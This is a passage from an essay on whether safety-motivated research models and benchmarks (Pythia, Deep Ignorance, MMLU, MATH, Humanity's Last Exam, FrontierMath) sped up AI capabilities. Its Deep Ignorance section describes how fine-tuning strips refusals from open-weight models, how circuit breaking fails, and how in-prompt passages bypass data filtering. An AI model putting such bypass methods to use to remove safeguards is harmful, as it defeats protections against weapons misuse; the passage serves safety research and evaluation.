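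Researchers with more computing power didn't need Pythia. For *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), they trained their own 8-billion-weight models on up to 3.5 trillion tokens, nearly 12 times as much text as Pythia was trained on. A hybrid of Mamba and the transformer beat the pure transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. A company deciding whether to build a large model this way would care much more about that experiment than about the original comparison.

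The Pythia paper also contains a small capabilities finding. Biderman and colleagues trained models with under a billion weights on batches (the text a model processes between updates) four to eight times the usual size without trouble. Developers had believed that such large batches would make small models learn badly. Bigger batches allow more chips to share the work, so a small model can finish training up to ten times sooner. Frontier developers had little use for this, since they already trained their large models on large batches.

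### Databricks' chatbot

Databricks had already turned GPT-J into an assistant called Dolly, and a few weeks later it released a second version built on the largest Pythia model. According to the *dolly-v2-12b Model Card*, Databricks trained the model further on about 15,000 instructions and answers that its employees had written. Many similar assistants were trained on the output of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's terms forbid using that output to build a competitor. "Everybody's releasing these models, but none of them could be used commercially," Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told VentureBeat.

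Most of what was new in Dolly 2.0 was therefore the employees' writing, which Databricks also gave away. Willison reported in *Free Dolly* that 5,000 employees had helped. Pythia supplied a bigger base model with a licence that allowed commercial use. Without it, Databricks could have stayed with GPT-J or moved to GPT-NeoX-20B, so Pythia added little to what EleutherAI had already made possible. It is less clear whether Databricks could have found an equally suitable model from a developer other than EleutherAI.

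Dolly 2.0 did not rival frontier models either. Databricks warned that it struggled with programming, mathematics, dates and "having a sense of humor", and that it lacked the original model's ability to write a well-formatted letter.

On the download page for *pythia-12b*, EleutherAI states that Pythia is for research and "not intended for deployment", but also that users may adapt it for deployment if they follow the licence. EleutherAI was sincere about the model's purpose, but stating it did not restrict what companies could do.

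### Deep Ignorance

In August 2025, EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the University of Oxford released another set of research models as part of their work on a safety problem that is especially serious for open models. Developers usually teach a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but the dangerous knowledge stays in its weights. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) explains that existing safeguards consistently fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The researchers instead tried to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place.

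This meant finding the documents on one subject among more than 400 million without running a large model on all of them. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the project, describes a blocklist of about 6,000 terms typical of papers on the biology behind biological weapons. A simple program kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, which accounted for about 92% of the pretraining text. A small classifier could then check the rest and restore harmless documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

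The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights and the same architecture as Pythia's model of that size. It trained each one on 550 billion tokens, and the last 50 billion contained extra scientific and instructional text. The training was identical apart from the filtering.

To see what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that the Center for AI Safety helped create. It covers knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so the team removed 405 items that other models could answer without seeing the question. In a second version of the test, the model judges each answer separately and can't compare them. The percentages below come from EleutherAI's download page for the unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. Guessing would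 score about 25% on each test.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, answers judged separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Blocklist alone throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| No filter, but with circuit breaking afterwards | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 |

Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up, did better than filtering on the multiple-choice test. The filter that used the classifier removed half of the model's advantage over guessing on that test and most of it on the other test, with almost no loss on MMLU. EleutherAI describes its best results as close to random chance, which is fair for the other test but overstates the result on the multiple-choice test.

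Filtering had a much clearer advantage when the team attacked the models. They fine-tuned each one for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the biology papers from which the test questions came. Circuit breaking soon failed, even when the team used ordinary Wikipedia articles instead. The filtered models improved on the test during the biology fine-tuning but stayed below the unfiltered model, and they learned nothing dangerous from the Wikipedia articles.

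Stephen Casper, one of the lead authors, went further in a statement from the University of Oxford (2025), saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper does not support that, because the scores did rise. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can fine-tune for 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get, since WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests.

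The filter was also easy to bypass, because the filtered models answered almost as well as the unfiltered one when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tried worked against fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

In later work, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, this did less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep and worked better on larger models. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the Deep Ignorance models' resistance may not come only from missing knowledge. Two models that behave identically can relearn a subject at different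 speeds because their weights are arranged differently.

### Why EleutherAI released the filtered models

EleutherAI published the code and 18 models, with checkpoints for most of them. It wanted other researchers to attack the filtered models, study how missing knowledge affects a network's internals, and compare filtering with methods that try to remove knowledge from a trained model. As a precaution, the team withheld its dataset of filtered pretraining text. O'Brien and colleagues expected little harm because the models were weaker than open ones of similar size and the project introduced no new attacks.

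Biderman told Fortune (2025) that public research of this kind is rare because few academic or nonprofit groups can afford it. OpenAI had said it filtered biological material from its own open model, but EleutherAI complained that no company had measured the effect of such filtering or explained how much text it removed.

Anthropic published something close to that a week after Oxford's announcement. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which cut a model's score on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance. The basic finding was therefore highly replaceable, but the released models were less so, because outsiders can use them to check the finding and look for its limits. Thinking Machines, an AI company, later listed both studies in *Announcing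 Safety Research Grants* as work applicants might build on.

Deep Ignorance could still contribute to spillover indirectly. If developers come to trust filtering, some may publish weights they would otherwise have kept private. Publishing them might be reasonable if the filter prevents misuse, but it would also give rivals a stronger model to build on.

### Size, design and publicity

Pythia's modest size made its weights less valuable to companies, but its research design made it more useful for capabilities work. Mamba's inventors wanted Pythia because it was consistent and well documented, and safety researchers wanted it for the same reasons. Calling it a research model does little to keep it from helping capabilities work. The spillover was probably small, mostly because the people who benefited could have used other models or trained their own.

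These models may also have had less spillover because they attracted less attention. Publicity did much to speed up the GPT-3 imitators that Cottier studied. An investor or rival laboratory might spend more on AI after the announcement of the world's largest open model, but is unlikely to do so because of a set of checkpoints for studying memorisation.

Pythia is widely used. EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* lists 526,447 downloads of the 70-million-weight model in one month in mid-2026, about four times as many as the 12-billion-weight version. The small model scores 25.9% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, so hardly anyone can be building a product on it. Research, teaching and automated software tests probably account for most of its downloads. The unfiltered Deep Ignorance model had only 225 downloads in a month.

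### What small models can show in 2026

The Pythia and Deep Ignorance models don't follow instructions, use tools or reason at length before answering, so researchers can't use them unmodified to test whether a capable AI agent would deceive its developers. Even within Pythia, the link between common facts and accuracy appeared only in the larger models, so a study of only the 70-million-parameter model would have missed it.

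A family of models at least lets researchers see whether an effect grows, shrinks or suddenly appears as models get bigger, so the poisoning and token-filtering results are more informative than a finding from one small model would be. Extending such a trend to a frontier system is still risky. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers have mostly found the early signs of new abilities in hindsight, and that methods for forecasting them remain underdeveloped.

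The trend may eventually reverse for filtering. When O'Brien summarised Deep Ignorance on an online forum, one commenter objected that a sufficiently clever model could work out the missing knowledge from general physics and chemistry, and that preventing this would require damaging the reasoning that makes the model useful. The paper's 6.9-billion-weight model, which scores 45% on MMLU, is too weak to test that objection.

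O'Brien and colleagues therefore asked for larger and more capable filtered models. Researchers could learn more about current systems from these, and companies would also find them more useful. EleutherAI may not have to build them itself, since the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford's Marin project and Nvidia now publish detailed accounts of how they train models. O'Brien recommends these accounts to safety researchers.

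## MMLU and MATH: tests that became targets

A company can train a model on the Pile or build a product on Pythia, but it can build very little with a test like MMLU. If MMLU sped up AI, it did so mainly by changing what developers aimed for and how they chose between options. Hendrycks and his colleagues followed MMLU with a mathematics test called MATH in March 2021. Hendrycks guessed that MMLU was the most used benchmark for language models and MATH the third in a September 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*.

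### What the tests ask

MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for medical licensing and graduate admission exams. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a sign barring salesmen, and an explosive charge buried in the driveway injures him. The model must pick one of four answers on whether the owner owes him damages, and why.

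The three smaller versions of GPT-3 did about as well as guessing, which scores 25%, and the largest got 43.9%. Untrained people from an online job marketplace got 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%. They used the 95th-percentile score on each original exam where they had it, such as about 87% for medical licensing, and made an educated guess where they didn't. A single person is unlikely to reach 89.8%, because the estimate assumes a different top candidate for each subject.

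MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. In an easy one, Tom has a red marble, a green marble, a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the model must work out how many different pairs he could choose (7). The problems aren't multiple-choice, so guessing hardly helps. The model writes its final answer inside a marked box, and a program checks it against the correct one.

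When MATH was released, the best model scored 6.9%. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) also had university students attempt 20 of the problems in an hour without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

### From guessing to saturation

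The MMLU paper said it was unclear whether making models bigger would be enough to solve its test. The MATH paper said this was quite unlikely to be enough for MATH. If the trend in its data continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ weights to score 40%, more than half a trillion trillion times as many as GPT-3 has.

Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva scored 50.3%. It had 540 billion weights, and Google had trained it further on about 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. In June 2023 the record was 69.6%, held by a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had adapted for mathematics. Another group soon reached 84.3% by letting GPT-4 run code, though many competition problems are much easier when a computer can try many possibilities.

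MMLU scores rose more steadily. The record was 67.5% in June 2022, and GPT-4 raised it to 86.4% in March 2023. Scores then stayed in the high 80s for about a year and a half. Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that this was because nobody had yet trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4, and that he expected the test to be saturated once scores reached the 90s. In the same month as that interview, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 passed 90% on both MMLU and MATH. Latent Space's *benchmarks 201* called 90% a natural plateau, since a model that scores much higher has probably memorised some of the answers.

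### The reasons in the papers, and the reasons since

The MMLU paper argued that language tests were becoming obsolete too quickly. Models had reached human level on one popular collection of tests within a year of its release, and on its harder successor about a year later. Pretraining also exposed models to text about medicine, law and history, but few tests measured how much of it they had learned. MMLU was meant to show researchers where models were weak. The paper also expressed the hope that it would be "an enduring and informative goalpost", so its use as a target was intended.

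The paper also gave a reason related to safety. Models did badly on law and morality, and Hendrycks and colleagues argued that systems aligned with human values would need to do well on both, so researchers should especially try to raise those scores. Knowing the law is a reasonable goal for an AI system, but it doesn't ensure that the system will obey the law. The easiest way to raise a score in professional law also turned out to be building a model that was more capable in general.

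The MATH paper is more openly about capabilities. It argues that bigger models alone would not be enough and calls for "new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community". Its introduction does not mention catastrophic risk. The closest it comes to safety is a suggestion that worked solutions could make a model's output more interpretable.

In the interview, four years after MMLU, Hendrycks told the story differently. He had been making a test of ethical understanding, but models kept getting better at it, so he looked for harder questions and thought of tort and criminal law. That led to the idea of using every exam that people give each other, and the team copied and pasted questions for about a month. MMLU then showed that models were worst at technical subjects, which led the team to make MATH, the first work that MMLU demonstrably influenced.

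He also gave an argument that is not in either paper. He said academics tended to understate what language models could do because exaggerated claims had hurt the field before, and that this was one reason ChatGPT surprised the world. On this view, a hard, broad exam is useful for safety because it makes progress difficult to deny. This is a better argument than the one about law and morality, but he made it after the tests had become famous and may not have given it much thought in 2020.

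Some language researchers disliked MMLU from the start. As Hendrycks recalled it, they feared it would reward models for memorising the internet instead of understanding English. They were worried about the direction of research, not its speed, but they assumed that a popular test changes what people work on. Hendrycks seems to share that assumption. Asked about the responsibilities of benchmark makers, he said there are some scores he would not want developers to raise, such as those on a test of practical skill in handling viruses. By 2022 he had already proposed a stricter rule for safety research, that it should not raise general capabilities.

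### How a test could speed up capabilities

The most obvious way a benchmark can speed up capabilities is by giving teams a goal. In *AI forecasting: two years in* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, the senior author of both papers, found that most of the gain behind the mid-2023 MMLU record came from scaling up. GPT-4 held that record, and OpenAI had not trained it specially for the exam. He found that the MATH record, however, came from work aimed at mathematics. Minerva, a year earlier, had also been a mathematics project. So MATH probably did attract effort, while the leading MMLU scores mostly rose because companies were building larger models anyway.

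It was also hard to raise a model's MMLU score by training it on one subject. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" reports an attempt with law. A small model trained on about 2,000 extra law questions scored 32.8%, and training it on 1.6 million case summaries as well raised its score to only 36.1%.

A benchmark can also supply training material. MMLU has very little, because it was designed for models that learn the subjects by reading, as people do. But MATH includes 7,500 training problems with worked solutions, and the team also released 23 gigabytes of further exercises. These included more than 100,000 problems from Khan Academy, a free teaching site, and about five million generated by computer. After pretraining on the exercises, a model with 0.1 billion weights did about as well on MATH as one 130 times larger that had trained only on the MATH problems. The exercises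 are a training dataset, so they affect capabilities in the same direct way as the Pile.

Developers used the practice problems. The podcast's host, who had tested GPT-4 before its release, remembered it putting final answers in a box, as MATH requires. Hendrycks said companies were probably training on the 7,500 problems, which he considered fair, and guessed that collecting a similar set would cost them several million dollars. That is several times Cottier's estimate for all the raw text behind GPT-3. Hendrycks's guess seems too high for a company willing to collect problems the way the MATH team did, since many of them were already on a public website.

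For the 2023 record, OpenAI had GPT-4 write solutions to the training problems, kept those that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them. OpenAI meant this training only to teach the model a tidy format. Steinhardt suspected that it also made the model more accurate, since a similar method had raised another model's score on grade-school problems from 74% to 82%.

Developers now train reasoning models with the same basic idea on a much larger scale. They give a model problems with checkable answers, let it try many times, and reinforce the attempts that reach the correct answer. MATH's boxed answers are well suited to this, and it may be the test's most important contribution to capabilities. This could hardly have been planned, because in 2021 "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that models did worse when they wrote out their steps before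 answering.

Benchmarks may also have sped up AI capabilities through publicity, by helping companies attract investment. Companies were still quoting MMLU in their marketing after scores had levelled off, according to Latent Space, and an investor who can't judge a model can compare two percentages. But no study seems to show that a better score brought in more money. Demonstrations probably matter more, since they drew the early attention to GPT-3, and ChatGPT became famous because people could talk to it.

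### Choosing web pages by exam results

A developer also needs tests to make hundreds of small decisions during training, such as which web pages to keep. A benchmark's influence on these decisions is much easier to document. In 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released a 15-trillion-token collection of web text called FineWeb and explained how it had made each choice.

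In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of the text at a time, for example with and without a certain filter, by training otherwise identical small models on each. They ran the models on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, and kept the version with the higher average score. They trained more than 70 models this way. At one stage they kept the three of 16 candidate filters that raised the average most. Together, these three removed about 22% of the text and added about 1% to the score. One of them dropped pages on which very few lines ended with punctuation.

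They then made a smaller set called FineWeb-Edu:

1. A large open model from Meta, Llama 3, rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for how educational they were. The team told it to think of grade-school and middle-school material, so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages.
2. The team trained a small, cheap classifier to imitate those ratings and ran it on all 15 trillion tokens.
3. They tried several cut-offs and settled on a rating of 3, which gave the best balance between knowledge tests such as MMLU and other tests such as HellaSwag. This left 1.3 trillion tokens.

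To check the result, they trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. The FineWeb model scored 33% on MMLU and the FineWeb-Edu model 37%. Guessing gets 25%, so the lead over guessing grew by half, from 8 points to 12. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. The FineWeb-Edu model had already reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. A model trained on the next-best public dataset needed about 300 billion tokens, nearly eight times as many, to do as well.

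Part of this gain is real, and part comes from preparing for the kind of questions on the exam. The classifier favoured pages on education and history over those on entertainment, business and travel. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting encyclopedia articles, academic papers and computer code, and worse at predicting ordinary web pages. *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes a small open model, likewise reports that FineWeb-Edu gave higher scores on MMLU and ARC, while a rival dataset with more conversational text did better on tests of common sense. The developers tried different proportions and settled on 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% of the rival, again based on the scores.

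So MMLU helped determine which text these models were trained on, and the models needed less text to learn the same amount. But MMLU was one of eight tests, and the gain was larger on ARC, a 2018 test from the Allen Institute for AI, which is not a safety organisation. Without MMLU, the team would probably have chosen much the same filter. Meta and Microsoft had also used similar filters privately before Hugging Face published its own, so the basic method was not new to the leading companies.

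MMLU could not have been used this way when it came out. Penedo and colleagues only used tests on which their small models scored above chance, and in 2020 even the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 couldn't do that on MMLU. The test only became useful for small-scale experiments after small models had improved a great deal.

### Cheap scores, and scores that disagree

All this depends on getting scores quickly. EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness is a free program that runs a model through many standard tests, so a developer doesn't have to write separate code for each. Multiple-choice questions are especially easy to score. The program can give the model a question, check the probability the model assigns to each answer, and take the most likely one, so nobody has to grade anything by hand.

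Hugging Face used the Harness to run its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that started in the summer of 2023 and soon became the standard one. According to Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*, the leaderboard began as an internal tool for the company's own experiments. It let anyone compare a new model with other open models, which gave small developers a reason to care about a few points on MMLU.

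A model's MMLU score depends on the program that runs the test. One program may compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, while another compares the probabilities of the full answers, and a model can do well by one method and badly by the other. When people noticed that Meta's LLaMA models ranked lower on the leaderboard than Meta's own paper suggested, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* ran the same models through three versions of the test: the original code, the Harness, and one from Stanford. Part of the problem was a fault in how the Harness split text into tokens. In a discussion thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user reported that a later version of the Harness would raise the scores of all LLaMA-based models by about five points on average and bring the largest LLaMA to 63.7%.

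Companies' own figures can also differ from outsiders'. Google's paper on its Gemini models reported an MMLU score of 71.8%, but outside researchers got 65.22%. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) uses this discrepancy to argue for shared, open testing programs. It also criticizes developers for often leaving out how they worded the questions. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* describes the same variety of wordings and settings for a newer science exam made up entirely of four-option multiple-choice questions.

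Differences of five or six points are larger than the whole gain from FineWeb-Edu. They matter less when one team compares its own models with the same program, as Hugging Face did, but they make it risky to conclude much from a small gap between the scores two companies announce.

By 2024 the best open models were also approaching human level on the leaderboard's tests, and may have seen some of the questions in training. Hugging Face replaced the tests with harder ones, and some models moved by as many as 59 places in the ranking, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. Developers chasing the old ranking had evidently been improving, at least in part, something narrower than general ability.

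The Harness probably helped followers more than leaders. A large company can write its own testing code, and Hugging Face used its own program for FineWeb. Safety researchers also benefit from scores that are easy to get, for instance when checking whether a safeguard has damaged a model. O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU this way in Deep Ignorance.

### The forecasting contest

The best evidence that the tests were useful for safety comes from people who failed to predict the scores. In August 2021, Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best results on four benchmarks, with a $5,000 prize pool for each. The forecasters gave these predictions for June 2022:

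| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Pass exams in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognise images altered to fool it | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the forecasters did. Their prediction that a model would pass 50% on MATH by 2025 had startled him, but a model did so three years early. The size of the miss was partly luck, because Google announced Minerva on the day the forecasts closed. Progress fell short of the forecasts only on the robustness benchmark, which was also the only one of the four about safety.

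A year later, the MMLU result was again far above the range predicted by the same platform's forecasters. Steinhardt made his own forecasts this time and did reasonably well, as did Metaculus, a site that combines predictions from many people.

A larger exercise in 2022 had a similar outcome. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI or "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that the superforecasters gave the eventual MATH result a probability of 9.3% and the eventual MMLU result 7.2%. Domain experts gave them 21.4% and 25%. Both groups' forecasts of when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad were even less accurate.

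These forecasting errors would have been much harder to see without fixed tests on which scores started low and had plenty of room to rise. People can usually keep disagreeing about whether AI is improving "faster than expected" because the phrase is vague, but a score of 50.3% against a forecast of 12.7% is hard to dispute. If surprises like this lead governments and companies to prepare earlier, the tests have helped safety in a way that would be hard to achieve otherwise.

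It is less clear how much the benchmarks have helped people judge the risks of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on its short-term questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The contest's results are therefore a good reason to expect rapid progress, but they don't help anyone decide whose view of the danger to trust. The scores that alarmed some readers were also good news for anyone selling or funding AI.

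The two tests have little direct role in policy. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It lists benchmark results among other factors regulators may consider, but sets no threshold score for MMLU or any other exam. Companies' risk policies mostly concern dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and a model's knowledge of MMLU subjects like marketing or European history is a poor guide to those. Safety researchers do use MMLU as a measure of general capability, to check whether supposed safety benchmarks measure anything else.

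### What developers would have used instead

MMLU would have been easy to replace. The exams it drew on were public, and by Hendrycks's account his team needed only about a month to copy the questions. OpenAI itself tested GPT-4 on a simulated bar exam and many other human exams. In 2022, Google and several hundred outside researchers released BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Later that year, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* introduced Stanford's HELM, a weaker example because it used MATH and MMLU for some of its tests. Without MMLU, a public exam of similar breadth would probably have appeared within a year or two.

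MATH was more unusual. At least one researcher told Steinhardt's group that it was pointless because models were nowhere near solving such problems. People who believed that would not have built the test themselves. But OpenAI published 8,500 grade-school problems with worked solutions seven months after MATH, and had already released a hand-written programming test. If the main spillover from MATH came from its checkable practice problems, OpenAI had other material for the same kind of training.

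The leading developers could also measure progress without MMLU or MATH, by testing how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, as Gao and colleagues did for the Pile. This measure improves smoothly as models grow. OpenAI built GPT-3, the model that did most to start the race, before either test existed.

However, a private test only lets a company see whether its own models are improving, not whether a rival's are better. Companies can only compete on a score they all report, and for about four years that score was MMLU. Without MMLU, they would have used another test, but it might have been narrower or become too easy sooner.

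No study seems to have measured how much MMLU or MATH changed the pace of AI progress. Hendrycks also contributed to capabilities directly, and the effect of that work is easier to measure. His first paper, from 2016, introduced GELU, a small mathematical function that determines how strongly each unit in a neural network responds. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he wrote the paper to learn the ropes before turning to safety, and that nearly every leading model now uses GELU or a close relative described in the same paper. Researchers can measure what GELU adds by training one network with it and one without, but they can't compare today's AI industry with one that never had MMLU.

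The indirect evidence mostly points to a small effect. Hendrycks said his group had compared open models and found a correlation of about 95% between benchmark performance and training compute, so other factors seem to explain little of the difference between models. But this comparison would miss any benefit that all the models shared, such as the benefit they would get if every developer used the same benchmarks to choose training data. The robustness test in Steinhardt's contest also shows that a benchmark can exist for years without bringing quick progress. Companies had much less to gain from making models hard to fool than from making them more knowledgeable.

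Researchers could test one of the guesses in this argument, the mechanism behind FineWeb, because Hugging Face published its code and all the models from its filtering experiments. They could remove MMLU from the average, check whether the same filters still came out ahead, and compare the resulting models on tasks that don't resemble exams. This would take very little compute compared with training a new model.

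## Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and METR's tests

By 2024 the best models had nearly saturated MMLU, and several nonprofits were making harder tests. People had already complained that benchmarks give developers something to aim at. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) still made a harder exam, Epoch AI collected mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days, and METR measured how long a task an AI agent can complete. All three wanted people to know how capable AI systems were becoming. They also tried harder than the MMLU team to control who saw the questions, although Epoch gave OpenAI most of the answers.

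### An exam that models had to fail

CAIS made Humanity's Last Exam with Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote them, competing for a $500,000 prize pool. One question is how many pairs of tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. About a quarter of the text-only questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer that a program can check. The specialists first had to try their questions on several leading models, and only those the models got wrong went on to expert reviewers.

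Phan and colleagues wanted to give scientists and policymakers a common reference point for discussing AI's progress, risks and governance. They cautioned that a high score would show expert knowledge on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself mean that a model could do research. That claim is more modest than the exam's name suggests. Like MMLU, the exam does little to measure how dangerous a model is.

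At launch, models scored between 2.7% and 13.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. The scores were low partly because the exam was designed to exclude most questions that the models of late 2024 could answer. *ReThinker* (2026) gives about 25% for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro that November. Models have improved so much since then that both figures are probably far below the best scores of late 2026.

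### Wrong answers in chemistry and biology

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, found some of the exam's questions puzzling when it tried its agents on them. In 2025, it and a team of experts concluded that 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists don't consider it noble, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

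FutureHouse blamed the incentives, because question writers had to submit questions that the models got wrong, while reviewers didn't have to verify an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes. Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong official answers. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions. It also keeps nearly all the faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

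Phan and colleagues responded by running their own checks. Experts disagreed with about 15.4% of the answers across the exam and about 18% in a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to reject a question, which is close to how FutureHouse had counted. Much of the dispute was therefore about how many experts have to object. Phan and colleagues argued that such disagreement is normal on very hard tests, and they started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep updating.

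Even if only 18% of the official answers in those subjects are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 82%. A much higher score would suggest that the model had memorised the official answers, including the wrong ones.

AI developers also wanted the mistakes fixed. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, including members of its Qwen model team, made a checked version of the exam called HLE-Verified because faulty questions can distort comparisons between models (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Alibaba probably wouldn't have spent its researchers' time on this if only policymakers cared about the scores.

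### FrontierMath and its funder

Epoch AI says its mission is to help the AI field and the public understand and measure AI capabilities accurately, and doesn't mention catastrophic risk in that description. Many people in AI safety still saw Epoch as part of their community, partly because most of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work.

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models solved about 2% of its problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. A few hours earlier, Epoch had added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. A LessWrong forum post the following month, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know about the funding. To prevent leaks, Epoch had asked the mathematicians to sign non-disclosure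 agreements and not to email the problems or use online editors.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes who funded the benchmark and who had access to it. Nat Friedman, who also helped fund EleutherAI, paid for a pilot. OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems, which it owned, and it could see all the problems and all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

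Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in the replies to the LessWrong post. The contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch also acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them.

The omission mattered to people with views on spillover. One commenter thought some contributors had believed they were reducing the risk of catastrophe by helping to build a clear warning sign, and that they would have refused to write problems for OpenAI. Another pointed out that people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit.

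A commenter estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. OpenAI could easily have paid that and hired mathematicians directly, so Epoch's main contribution was probably its organisation and reputation. FrontierMath is therefore fairly replaceable as an internal test. But a test run by OpenAI alone would have been much less useful to the public, because Epoch could at least evaluate everyone's models.

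### Whether OpenAI trained on the problems

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on FrontierMath. Nat McAleese of OpenAI went further and said the company had not used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3. The timing supports him, since mathematicians only started writing problems around September 2024 and OpenAI announced o3 that December. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement.

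But outsiders couldn't check this. Besiroglu initially wrote as if Epoch already had a set of problems that OpenAI had never seen. At about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician said he was still developing the set and that Epoch couldn't vouch for the 25% until it had run its own test, though he personally believed the score was genuine. When Epoch described the 50-problem set, it said OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

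The verbal agreement also didn't address the main worry about spillover, which is that a company can use test scores to make design choices without training on the test, as Hugging Face did for FineWeb. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one critic argued that most of the benefit comes from this use, and that a single score for each finished model would help a developer much less. McAleese denied this use too, but only for o1 and o3.

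The critic was particularly worried about companies using the test to compare small experimental models. Like MMLU when it was new, FrontierMath was too hard for that in 2024. A model that scores 2% solves about six of 300 problems, so a gain of two or three problems could easily be luck. The test would have been more useful for improving large models that already solved a fair number of the problems, as OpenAI's did by December.

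Another commenter, who had helped explain this concern, still expected FrontierMath to do more good than harm by informing the world. They thought the speed of the final transition to very powerful AI mattered more than its date, and doubted FrontierMath would affect that speed.

### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

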